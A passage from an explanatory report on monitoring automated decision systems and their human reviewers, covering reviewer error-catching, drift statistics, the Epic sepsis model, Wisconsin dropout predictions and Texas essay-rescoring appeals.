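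Planting errors is mainly a way to measure how many errors reviewers catch, though it might also keep them alert. Suppose a bank puts 40 files with known errors among the 2,000 that a team reviews, and the team catches 26. The catch rate is 65%, but with so few planted files the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 80%. Even this rough estimate can't be obtained from the override rate. The bank must remove the planted files before anyone acts on them, and the errors must resemble real ones. A subtle bias against market traders is harder to plant than a missing income figure. Hospitals would need to take more care, because an error planted in a real patient's record could affect that patient's treatment.

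Selective referral sends people only the cases where the model is least certain. Suppose a lender refers 1,000 of its 10,000 monthly applications, and the model is wrong on 30% of those and 3% of the rest. Reviewers then see 300 of the 570 errors. If they catch 65% of those 300, they correct 195. But if they override 20% of the 700 correct recommendations, they introduce 140 new errors, for a net gain of 55 correct decisions. The lender would do better to reduce these mistaken overrides than to refer more cases to the same staff.

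*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers who might lose when a model refers uncertain decisions to a person. If a loan officer turns an uncertain approval into a refusal, the applicant is worse off than with the model alone, and prejudice could make this more common for some groups. Referral is most valuable when the model lacks data on people like the applicant and the officer knows more, perhaps from having worked with market traders. Some people do make these decisions well, and *Man and machine* cites a 2025 study in which a subset of judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. But according to *Unequal Uncertainty*, nobody has worked out how to identify such people in advance.

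Giving reviewers more time is the simplest remedy, but it is often the most expensive and is not enough on its own. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had more than 12 minutes per case, and planted errors still lowered their scores. In another trial, by Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. At ten minutes each, reviewing the lender's 10,000 monthly applications would take almost 1,700 hours, the work of about ten full-time staff, while reviewing only the 1,000 referred cases would take about one full-time employee.

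### Rare errors and long shifts

An experiment that plants errors in half of its cases provides little evidence of how well reviewers would catch errors from a system that errs once in 200 cases. A nurse who deals with 40 alerts a day would see such an error about once a week, and her attention might well fade in between in a way that a 75-minute session can't reproduce. But she might also learn over months that the system misreads patients on dialysis, and watch for those errors. Participants who see six cases and aren't told the outcomes can't learn such patterns.

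A doctor with a real patient also has more at stake than a volunteer with a written case, and may check more carefully or be more afraid to overrule a system that the hospital has approved. Chen and colleagues cite a study of a language model in African primary care in which 67 of 115 actively harmful recommendations (58%) reached the final clinical notes, which is worse than the failure rate when CORA misled physicians. The study covers a single deployment, and a harmful recommendation in the notes does not prove that the patient was harmed, but it suggests that over-reliance is not limited to artificial tasks.

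Experiments are most useful for comparing two review designs before an institution chooses one, and less useful for predicting how many errors its staff will catch. Many are also weak by ordinary research standards. *Man and machine* mentions an evidence review that found a serious risk of bias in more than half of the studies it covered and rated the strength of the evidence as low.

### Supervisors' doubts about a person in every decision

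Some financial supervisors have concluded that institutions ask too much of individual reviewers. In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, questioned the use of a human in the loop to govern AI and suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). On this view, a bank should be responsible for how the whole process performs and can't excuse a bad result by saying that an employee approved it.

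The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that banks and insurers at meetings in late 2025 said agentic AI challenges the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that members of a consortium it convened also thought keeping a person in the loop might become increasingly strained. Simple arithmetic supports their concern, because if an agent takes 50,000 small actions a day, a person who spends ten seconds approving each one needs almost 139 hours.

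In its June 2026 consultation, the FSB kept human oversight but called it meaningful only if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". A bank that rewards its loan officers for speed gives them little incentive to intervene, even if they have the formal authority. The FSB suggested that institutions track overrides, analyse the patterns and investigate staff who approve everything.

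The main objection to the supervisors' view is that a well-run process can still wrong an individual, such as the nurse whose credit file contains another person's missed payments. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, notes that the EU's Court of Justice has linked human intervention to the fairness of automated decisions. The Berlin research institute HIIG calls human judgement indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases. The experiments cast doubt on HIIG's claim as a general rule, because a person given the same file as the model often does no better than the model. The FSB's own list of forms of oversight includes "contestability", which would let customers appeal against AI-enabled loan refusals.

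Both sides can be right, because checking every decision and reviewing a disputed one are different jobs. The reviewers in these experiments mostly had the same information as the AI and no hint of where the errors were. The nurse would tell the reviewer what is wrong and could supply her bank statements. The reviewer could still rely too much on the model's score after starting from it, so a lender would do well to hide the score until the reviewer has read the new evidence and reached a view. That would be too slow for 10,000 applications a month, but it is practical for the few that people dispute.

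## Long-term observation of deployed systems

Most experiments with human reviewers last about an hour, but a hospital or bank may use the same model for years. Records from those years can reveal problems that a short test would miss, such as a model that slowly loses accuracy after nurses change how they enter vital signs. Researchers can't control what else changes in that time, so they often can't be sure why a model got worse.

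### Four clinical systems over 18 to 24 months

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) uses the records of one large healthcare organisation to trace four AI systems through 18 to 24 months of routine use. Each had passed validation before launch, and together they made about 1.8 million predictions. The study excluded any system that staff had retrained or whose threshold they had changed, so it shows what happens to models that no one adjusts.

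The study compared each model's AUC and calibration at validation, in the first six months of use, and afterwards. The calibration slope shows whether predicted risks are as spread out as the real ones. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the model exaggerates the differences in risk between patients. For example, if a model with a slope of 0.71 predicts that one patient's odds of going to intensive care are ten times another's, the real odds differ only about fivefold.

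| System | What it predicts | Delay before the outcome label | AUC (validation, first six months, later) | Calibration slope (same periods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 1–3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B | Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C | A diagnosis in specialist clinics | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
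| D | An adverse outcome within 30 days, from CT or MRI scans | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In Systems A and B, calibration clearly changed first. In the first six months, their calibration slope fell by 0.13, while their AUC fell by only 0.01, which could have been chance. A team that watched only the AUC would have seen nothing wrong, although the risk estimates had become unreliable and the number of patients above the alert threshold may have changed. In System D, by contrast, the AUC fell early and ended 0.07 lower, the largest drop of the four. Its slope fell the least, so a team that watched only calibration would have underestimated the problem.

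Kopanitsa also looked for changes that accompanied the loss of calibration. The slope tended to fall when more inputs were missing or arrived late. In Systems A and B, these were mostly recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and forms that staff had not finished. The slope had almost no association with changes in patient demographics or, in the two systems for which Kopanitsa had the logs, with how staff acknowledged or overrode alerts. The finding about alerts is another reason not to rely on the override rate as a warning.

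*AI Gone Astray* (2022) also traces a decline in performance to changes in how hospitals record data. It reports tests of models built to imitate two commercial sepsis predictors. Models using Epic's published list of inputs lost 0.08 to 0.20 of AUC over time, largely because US hospitals changed their diagnosis codes in 2015. Models using a competitor's more stable inputs lost 0.02 to 0.05. Epic's own model may have behaved differently, since these were reconstructions trained on a research dataset.

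One organisation's records can show that validated models may decline within months even if nobody changes them, but not how common this is. Kopanitsa warns against treating the rates of decline as universal. It is also less certain that missing data caused the decline than that the decline happened. If missing data and miscalibration both rise steadily for 20 months, they will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Kopanitsa's analysis accounted for time and checked whether the missing data came first, which helps, but it still establishes only an association. The study didn't measure harm to patients or describe what the organisation did about the decline.

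Dutta and colleagues detected no drift in a shorter study, but they did not track calibration over time. They ran the second Epic sepsis model silently at Mass General Brigham for almost six months and measured weekly how well it separated septic patients from others. Systems A and B would probably have passed the same test in their first six months.

### Input checks and the population stability index

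Staff can count missing inputs as soon as the model runs, so the count can serve as a warning even if missing inputs aren't causing the problem. Staff can also track the delay before data arrive, the number of alerts and the distribution of scores without outcome labels.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how monitoring recall rates led to a quick correction at one screening service. The AI initially flagged 11.3% of women for recall, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. After about two weeks, the researchers changed the AI's threshold, and its recall rate fell to 6.7%. They could do this without waiting to learn which women had cancer, but a recall rate close to the target doesn't show that the AI flags the right women.

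Lenders often summarise a change in their applicants with the population stability index (PSI). They divide applicants into bands, for example by score, and compare the share in each band now with the share when they built the model:

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

Here e is the expected share in a band, a is the actual share, and Σ means adding up the results for all bands. Suppose a lender expected 50% of applicants in its low-risk band, 30% in the middle and 20% in the high-risk band, and now finds 40%, 30% and 30%. The low-risk band contributes (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4/0.5), or 0.022. The middle band contributes nothing, and the high-risk band contributes (0.3 − 0.2) × ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.041, so the PSI is about 0.06. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action and one above 0.25 indicates a major shift.

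The rule of thumb doesn't account for the number of applicants, which matters a great deal for a small lender. Even if nothing has changed, the average PSI is about the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of applicants. With ten bands and 50 applicants, that is 0.18, so a small lender's PSI would often exceed 0.1 by chance. With 5,000 applicants, it is about 0.002.

A PSI of zero can also hide a serious problem, because the formula doesn't include outcomes. Suppose borrowers in the three bands used to default at rates of 2%, 5% and 10%, for an overall rate of 4.5%. If a recession doubles the rate in every band but the mix of applicants stays at 50%, 30% and 20%, the PSI is zero even though the lender has twice as many defaults. Conversely, in the example with a PSI of 0.06, the lender has more high-risk applicants, but the model is as accurate as before if borrowers in each band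 still default at the old rate.

*Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI for Medical AI Ethics Policy* distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the patterns the model has learned. Input checks can detect data drift within days, but an institution needs data on outcomes to detect concept drift reliably.

### Calibration checks and control charts

A calibration check on a hospital model works like a bank's back-test. The team compares predicted and observed events in each risk band, which shows whether the model is wrong at every risk level or only for some patients.

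A team that checks a model every week will eventually see a bad week by chance. Control charts, which factories have used for a century, set a limit that allows for this. Suppose a hospital learns the outcomes of 50 cases a week, and its model normally misses 2% of them, or one a week. If the hospital investigates whenever it finds four or more missed cases in a week, it will have a false alarm about once a year. If the rate of missed cases rises to 3%, an alarm will take about 16 weeks on average.

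A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up excesses too small to trigger a weekly limit. Each week the hospital subtracts 1.25 (a value between the normal rate and the rate it wants to detect) from the number of missed cases and adds the result to a running total, which it never lets fall below zero. Counts of 2, 2, 1, 3 and 2 would bring the total to 3.75, although no single week reached four. The hospital investigates when the total passes a limit it has set in advance.

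According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, researchers have proposed many monitoring tools, but each typically deals with one aspect of monitoring, and only a few recent reports describe systems in operation.

### How long it takes to notice a decline

A hospital that wants reasonable certainty needs more cases than people tend to expect. Suppose it wants to know whether missed cases have risen from 2% to 3%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. The number of labelled cases it needs is:

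n = [1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)]² ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,400

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% chance of detection. At 50 labelled cases a week, the hospital needs 28 weeks, during which the model misses about 14 more cases than it would have before the change. Larger changes can be detected much sooner because the required number of cases is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the change.

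| Labelled cases a week | Rise from 2% to 3% | Rise from 2% to 4% | Rise from 2% to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (a larger hospital) | 28 weeks | 8 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 10 (a small hospital) | 140 weeks | 39 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 5 (a group that makes up a tenth of the larger hospital's cases) | 280 weeks | 78 weeks | 23 weeks |

The small hospital would need almost three years to notice the smallest of these changes, and by then it may well have replaced the model. A small lender that makes ten loans a week and waits a year for each outcome would need nearly four years.

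Small numbers of cases limit subgroup checks the most. The larger hospital could detect a tripling of missed cases among all its patients in about two weeks, but would need more than five months to detect it in a group that makes up a tenth of them. If it checks 20 groups and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, it should expect an average of one false alarm per round of checks. It can require stronger evidence before acting, but then it needs even more cases. A subgroup report from a small institution that finds no problems is therefore weak evidence that the model works equally well for everyone.

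Small institutions can pool their data with others, as the FDA's new monitoring project is meant to do for medical devices. They can also investigate individual errors, since a single missed case may reveal that laboratory results are no longer reaching the model. Such investigations can find broken data feeds and gross mistakes, but not a risk estimate that is slightly too low for everybody.

### The Epic sepsis model since 2021

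*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in June 2021, exposed the weaknesses of Epic's first sepsis model. The researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the septic patients (67%).

Many of the septic patients that Epic's model did identify were already getting treatment. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time, so the hospital would have had to assess about 38 patients with alerts to find one such patient. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's internal documents.

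Epic replied that the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The company said Michigan's alert threshold was low and suited to a rapid-response team that "wants to cast a wide net", and it rejected the charge of secrecy, saying customers could see the model's full formula. The low threshold explains some of the false alarms, but at a higher one the model would have missed even more septic patients than the 67% it did miss. The threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

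Epic had a better defence in the definition of sepsis, because its own figures relied on billing codes, whereas the Michigan researchers also used clinical criteria. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the lead researcher accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but considered a definition based on billing codes alone imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients that associated its system with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. Deaths matter more than AUC, and the Michigan validation did not set out to measure them, but an association doesn't show that the model caused the reduction.

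Later studies of the first version mostly supported the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies covering more than 900,000 hospital stays and calculated an average AUC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis and complex illness were more common (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). Another Michigan study found that the model couldn't separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began, which is when an alert would be useful (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

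Epic's deterioration index, which predicts whether a patient will need intensive care or die, had an average AUC of 0.79 in outside studies, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites. Because Epic's figures were not always too optimistic, a hospital can't correct them by subtracting a fixed amount.

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun work on the new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the 2021 study appeared. The study's publication therefore cannot have prompted the revision, though it may have influenced the final design. Earlier criticism or customers' complaints may also have played a part.

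The second version performed substantially better than the first. In the comparison by Wong and colleagues, its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. With the threshold set to catch 60% of septic patients, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the second version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first. The second version also did nearly as well when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. However, it still gives no reliable score in the first hour of a hospital stay without a blood count, and at Michigan 30% of septic patients met the criteria for sepsis before it could give a reliable score.

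Evaluations of the new version differ on how to handle its many alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing, in which an alert suppresses further alerts for the same patient for a set period, such as eight hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested a version at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, that had not been trained locally. The model had an AUC of 0.86 when the researchers judged each patient by their highest score, but only 0.62 when they judged every prediction by what happened in the next eight hours. Eight hours of silencing reduced the latter figure to 0.53, little better than guessing, probably because early false alarms suppressed correct later alerts. Local training might improve these figures, but a hospital should test its silencing rule along with the model.

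None of these evaluations, including the one by Dutta and colleagues, followed the second version long enough to show whether it will stay accurate.

### Accurate predictions in Wisconsin's schools

The sepsis evaluations mostly measure whether the model's predictions were right, but in Wisconsin, researchers could also study whether accurate predictions helped pupils. From 2012 to 2023 the state used its Dropout Early Warning System to estimate each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, and sorted pupils into low, moderate and high risk. School counsellors mainly used these labels to decide which new high-school students to help first.

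*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined four year groups with about 215,000 students. Nearly 97% of students rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those rated moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those rated high-risk. The AUC was 0.80. The scores consistently understated students' chances of graduating, but students with higher scores still graduated more often, so the overall ranking was little affected.

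The miscalibration differed by race, which made it more harmful. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, white students had scores of about 0.35 and non-white students about 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore put a white student ahead of a non-white student with the same actual risk. Data from one small district would not have been enough to measure this difference reliably.

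Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped using a method called regression discontinuity. The system labelled a student high-risk if the upper end of the estimated range for their chance of graduating was below the state's cut-off of 78.5%. Students just below and just above the cut-off were nearly identical apart from the label, so a difference in their graduation rates should show the label's effect.

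The high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points compared with the moderate-risk label, but the 95% confidence interval ran from -2 to 11.6 points. The moderate-risk label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points compared with the low-risk label, and that interval also included zero.

The study therefore doesn't show whether the labels helped. A rise of nearly five points would be large, roughly the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the comparison covered only 1,888 students close to the line, and detecting such an effect reliably would have taken about four times as many. It also didn't measure the effect on students at much higher risk, who may have gained more or less. A US government trial that randomly assigned early warning systems to about half of 73 schools found slightly less chronic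 absence after a year, but no change in the other outcomes it measured.

The labels may have done little because schools didn't know what to do with them or lacked the money to act. Nobody systematically collected data on the help students received, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* points out, so researchers can't tell whether the help failed or never arrived. A state that monitored only accuracy would have seen good results every year and had no reason to check whether students were being helped. If the help had worked very well, accuracy would have fallen, as it can when a hospital's alerts succeed.

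Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools needed individual scores. Information about schools and districts identified students to help about as well as the full model did, and five schools accounted for 10% of dropouts in the state. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that working at this level offers "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". The state could direct money and training to those schools. Doing so would change the policy behind the system, which is what Argyris calls double-loop learning. A more accurate model would not have prompted that change. The researchers caution that the result depends on Wisconsin's highly segregated schools and may not hold in a city such as New York.

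### Credit models during and after the pandemic

Banks rarely publish how individual credit models perform over time, so outsiders have to infer much of it from what happened to borrowers. The pandemic was an unusually severe test. US unemployment rose from less than 4% in February 2020 to almost 15% in April. A model trained on earlier recessions would have predicted a sharp rise in defaults. Instead, missed payments on household debt fell over the following year, as the government sent people money and lenders let many of them pause their payments.

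The pauses also changed the meaning of the outcome label. Under the relief law of March 2020, a US lender that agreed to pause payments generally had to keep reporting the borrower as up to date if they were up to date before the pause. Some people who couldn't pay therefore looked the same in the data as people who could. From 2022, after most of the support had ended, more borrowers fell behind on credit cards and car loans.

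A bank that recalibrated its model quickly could have taken on too much risk. Suppose the model predicted a default rate of 4% in 2021, but only 2% of borrowers defaulted because of temporary government support. The bank halves every estimate and still refuses anyone above 8%, so it now accepts people whose old estimate was as high as 16%. If the old relation between applicants' files and defaults returns in 2023, the riskiest of these borrowers default at twice the rate the bank intended to allow. The recalibration was correct for the 2021 data, but the bank treated a temporary change as a lasting one, and it could not have used any drift statistic to find out how long the support would continue.

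### Recalibration, restriction or withdrawal

The right response to an alarm depends on what has changed. Kopanitsa's results suggest checking the data first. If a laboratory system has started to deliver results two hours late, staff should repair the connection. Recalibrating the model to allow for the missing results might improve its estimates for a while, but they would be wrong again once somebody fixed the delay.

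If the data are sound, *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends starting with the smallest repair, which is to adjust the model's intercept and slope. Changing the intercept moves all the predictions up or down, and changing the slope makes them more or less spread out. The team can estimate these two numbers from far fewer cases than it needs to retrain the whole model. This adjustment could help with Systems A and B in their first months, but it doesn't change how the model ranks cases, so it would not recover the 0.07 of AUC that System D lost.

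A model that ranks people poorly needs retraining, perhaps with different inputs. In *AI Gone Astray*, retraining the Epic-style models without diagnosis codes reduced their loss of AUC by 0.15. The team must also check whether the system's own decisions have distorted the new labels. The maker of a medical device may need an authorised update plan or a new application before it can release the retrained model.

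Restricting a system's use helps while the cause of a fault is unknown, or when the fault affects only some cases. A hospital could stop using a sepsis score for dialysis patients and keep it for everyone else, or a lender could send all applications from one broker to a loan officer. Kopanitsa's proposed framework would let an institution take such steps when it sees missing data or other early signs, before outcomes confirm the problem. Acting this early is sensible for measures that take little effort and are easy to reverse. Retraining on the same weak evidence would be riskier, because the institution could replace a sound model with a worse one.

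*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* advises hospitals to choose between recalibrating, retraining, restricting and withdrawing a system according to the level of risk. That risk depends on what staff would do without the system. System A's AUC had fallen to 0.78, but if the ward's only alternative were a nurse's occasional check, patients could be worse off without the model. Withdrawal can be right even if a model is still accurate. Researchers who counted sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals during the pandemic observed that correct alerts might still have been unsuitable, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, not Covid-19 (Healthcare IT News, *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*).

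A small institution that updates its model too often can easily end up adjusting it to random variation. Suppose a clinic sees 200 labelled cases a month and, on average, 10% of them have the event. In most months the observed rate will be between 6% and 14%, even if nothing has changed. If the clinic recalibrates each month to match the previous one, a patient with a true risk of 10% could get an estimate of 6% in March and 14% in April. Using a year of data would narrow the range to about 9% to 11%, but the model would respond more slowly to a real change.

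Frequent updates also make each version harder to judge. The hospital with 50 labelled cases a week needs 28 weeks to detect a rise in missed cases from 2% to 3%. If it releases a new version every 13 weeks, it collects only 650 cases on each, fewer than half of the 1,400 it needs. Every version could miss 3% of cases when the original missed 2%, and the hospital would probably not find out by testing each one separately. It can reduce this risk by running the original model silently alongside each update on the same patients, and by updating only when it has evidence that the current version has declined.

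## Records of appeals and rescoring

When a student or patient contests a decision, the institution gets a second judgement on it, often within weeks, whereas a small hospital may need years to see a trend in missed cases. An appeal can correct one person's result and give the institution evidence that its system is making the same mistake elsewhere. That evidence is hard to interpret because people choose which decisions to contest and a review can often change the result in only one direction.

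### Rescored essays in Texas

Texas introduced the scoring engine for its STAAR tests largely to save money. Since 2023, state law has required at least a quarter of the points to come from questions that aren't multiple choice. In 2024 students wrote about 15.8 million answers to these questions, and the state had 21 days to mark and report them. The Texas Education Agency estimated that hand-marking them all would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million, according to the Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals' *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025).

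The automated scoring engine for STAAR, the Texas state test, now marks about three quarters of written answers without a person. When the engine's confidence in a mark is low, often because the answer is on the border between two scores, a trained scorer marks the answer and the scorer's mark is used, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023).

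By late July 2025, districts and parents had asked for a person to rescore about 21,600 tests from a school year in which students took more than 3 million reading tests. *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (The Dallas Morning News, 2025) reports that nearly 6,200 of the scores, or 28%, had changed. Dallas sent 5,420 tests, and 35% of their scores rose. At one Dallas high school, scores rose on 22 of 59 rescored tests, and seven students went from failing to passing English. Some of them no longer had to take a remedial class, but the new results arrived weeks after the school year ended.

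The most striking results were in third grade, where most pupils are eight or nine. Dallas submitted roughly 450 third-grade tests for rescoring. Of these, 85% received higher scores, and nearly 40% gained at least four points on a 10-point scale. Statewide, about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted received higher scores.

The agency charges $50 for each rescoring that leaves the score unchanged, and it never lowers a score. On these terms, Dallas would owe about $176,000 for the tests that didn't change, or $93 for each score that rose. Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* reports that the fee led Dallas to limit its requests. The high school's principal doubted that parents there, most of whom have low incomes, would risk $50 themselves. The fee discourages hopeless requests, but two students with equally under-marked essays can also end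 up with different marks because only one district could afford to check.

Arlington, another Texas district, paid more than $170,000 for the agency to rescore 4,300 tests by hand, according to CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*. The fee was $50 for each score that didn't change, which suggests that at most about 900 scores, or a fifth, went up. The state left the new scores out of the school ratings it published in August, according to Arlington ISD (2025). The district appealed, and in December the agency acknowledged that several schools had received inaccurate ratings. Six schools got a better grade, including one that went from an F to a D.

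### The agency's defence and the court's ruling

The agency points out that the changed scores are a tiny share of all tests. It also told one superintendent that districts mostly submit tests whose scores have a reasonable chance of rising, that people had originally marked some of the contested answers, and that writing scores inevitably vary. These are fair points, and a test of the engine supports the last one. The agency ran answers from spring 2023, which only people had marked, through the engine. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, from ESC Region 13, a regional service centre for Texas schools, reports that the engine matched a human marker exactly at least as often as two human markers matched each other. But an average over all the tests could hide a fault in one grade.

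A group of districts sued to stop the state from publishing school ratings based on the 2024 tests, partly because they doubted the engine. The appeals court ruled against them in July 2025. It reasoned that essay questions don't have precise scores, so rescoring can show whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". The state's experts had defended the engine in detail, and the districts had called no testing expert.

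The court's reasoning is sound for a single essay but weaker for thousands, because a large set of second marks can show whether the engine tends to mark too high or too low, even if nobody can say which mark was right in each case. The districts had asked for records of rescoring requests from 2021 to 2024, which covers years before and after the engine was introduced. A dissenting judge would have allowed a limited search, but the majority thought the request far too broad. The records would have allowed a useful comparison with spring 2023, when people marked every essay. If the share of rescored essays whose marks rose was just as high then, the engine is probably not the cause of the increases.

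### Selected cases and one-way corrections

The 6,200 changed scores were about 0.2% of all the reading tests and 28% of those sent for rescoring, but neither figure is the engine's error rate. Using the 0.2% as an error rate would assume that every uncontested test was scored correctly. If 5% of those tests had marks that were too low, the true share of tests with wrong scores would be about 5.2%, but the rescoring records would be the same. The 28% comes from tests that districts picked because the marks looked wrong. Both figures also include answers that people had marked.

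The rule against lowering scores distorts the records further. Suppose the engine has no bias, and a second reader would give 70% of essays the same mark, 15% a higher one and 15% a lower one. If districts sent in essays at random, 15% would rise and none would fall, so the engine would seem too harsh. Now suppose that teachers read the essays first and leave out half of those that wouldn't rise. Then about 26% of the requests would succeed, close to the actual 28%.

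The third-grade results are much harder to explain this way. For the same unbiased engine to produce a 70% success rate, teachers would have to leave out more than 90% of the essays whose scores wouldn't rise. Readers may disagree more often about young children's writing, but rises of four points or more suggest more than ordinary disagreement. These results are therefore a good reason to investigate the engine, although they don't show how many third graders got the wrong mark.

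KRGV reported nearly 65,000 contested results for spring 2026, about three times as many as in the July 2025 count. Of these, more than 13,300, or only about 20%, received higher scores. Districts may previously have sent only their most promising cases and now included more doubtful ones, which would lower the share. The engine may also have improved, or the state may have corrected some essay scores before anyone contested them. The success rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

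### A random audit of 1,000 essays

To estimate the error rate, the state could choose 1,000 machine-scored essays at random. Two experienced markers would read each essay without seeing the engine's mark, and a third would settle any disagreement. The agreed mark could be higher or lower than the engine's. It would still be a judgement, but it would be better evidence than a rescoring result, which the court objected was only one second opinion.

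Suppose the audit finds that the engine marked 60 essays too low (6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5% to 7.5%) and 30 too high (3%, with an interval from about 2% to 4%). A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the engine is somewhat harsh. If it marked three quarters of 3 million essays, it marked between about 100,000 and 170,000 of them too low, compared with at most 6,200 found through appeals.

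The audit would be less precise for individual grades. Texas has eight reading tests with essays, so each would contribute about 125 essays to the sample. If 6% of these were marked too low, the true rate for that test could be from about 2% to 10%. But a fault as large as the one the third-grade appeals suggest would be obvious. If 50 of the 125 third-grade essays were marked too low, the true rate would be at least 31%.

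If markers disagreed about 300 essays, the audit would need 2,300 readings. At the agency's fee of $50 each, these would cost $115,000, less than Arlington spent on its appeals. The state could do part of the work for less, because people already mark at least a quarter of the answers. If some of those answers come from a random sample and the scorers can't see the engine's mark, the agency could publish how often scorers give a higher mark than the engine, and how often a lower one, in each grade.

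In a 2012 study, the US Federal Trade Commission helped about 1,000 randomly selected consumers check their credit reports and dispute anything that looked wrong. About one in five got at least one correction, and about one in 20 had a credit score change by more than 25 points. The study measured errors in the data, not in lenders' decisions, so its rates aren't comparable with those from Texas. Unlike dispute records, though, it included people who would never have thought to check their reports.

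### Automatic rescoring near a boundary

Since December 2025, Texas has automatically had a person rescore a student's essay on a reading test if the student's total is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency (2026)). A state law, House Bill 8, requires this from the 2027–28 school year, but the agency started early, according to its *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. Nobody has to ask for the rescoring or risk a fee, so it also helps students whose parents and districts would never have complained.

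The rule covers the students for whom one more point matters most, but it misses some of the largest errors. Suppose the pass mark is 40 points. A student with 39 gets a second reading. Another has 36 because the engine gave an essay two points out of ten when it deserved seven. The right mark would raise the total to 41, but the rule doesn't apply to a student with 36. A third student has exactly 40 because the engine's score was one point too high, and keeps the pass.

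Districts receive a report with the original and new marks for each automatic rescore, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Additional STAAR Reports*. These reports could be better evidence about the engine than appeals, because a fixed rule selects which essays to rescore. If the state combined the reports and separated engine-marked essays from human-marked ones, it could check whether third-grade marks still rise unusually often.

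In August 2026 the agency corrected scores on another type of question without waiting for appeals. Students answer these questions by typing a number, a word or a short phrase. The agency's experts reviewed the answers in more than 1.6 million exams and gave extra credit to about 27,200 students, The Texas Tribune reported. For example, they might accept "ferst" for "first". The agency applied its findings to every affected student and updated the school ratings, and again no score could fall. The scoring engine had not marked any of these answers, so the corrections are not evidence against it.

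### The Massachusetts scoring error of 2025

In Massachusetts, one teacher's complaint led to the correction of about 1,400 essay scores. The state sends districts preliminary results from its MCAS tests and gives them time to report problems before the results become final. In mid-July 2025, an elementary school teacher in Lowell noticed that some scores didn't fit the essays. A district official reread three of them. One was off by one point, another was off by two, and the third had received zero out of seven but deserved a six, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*.

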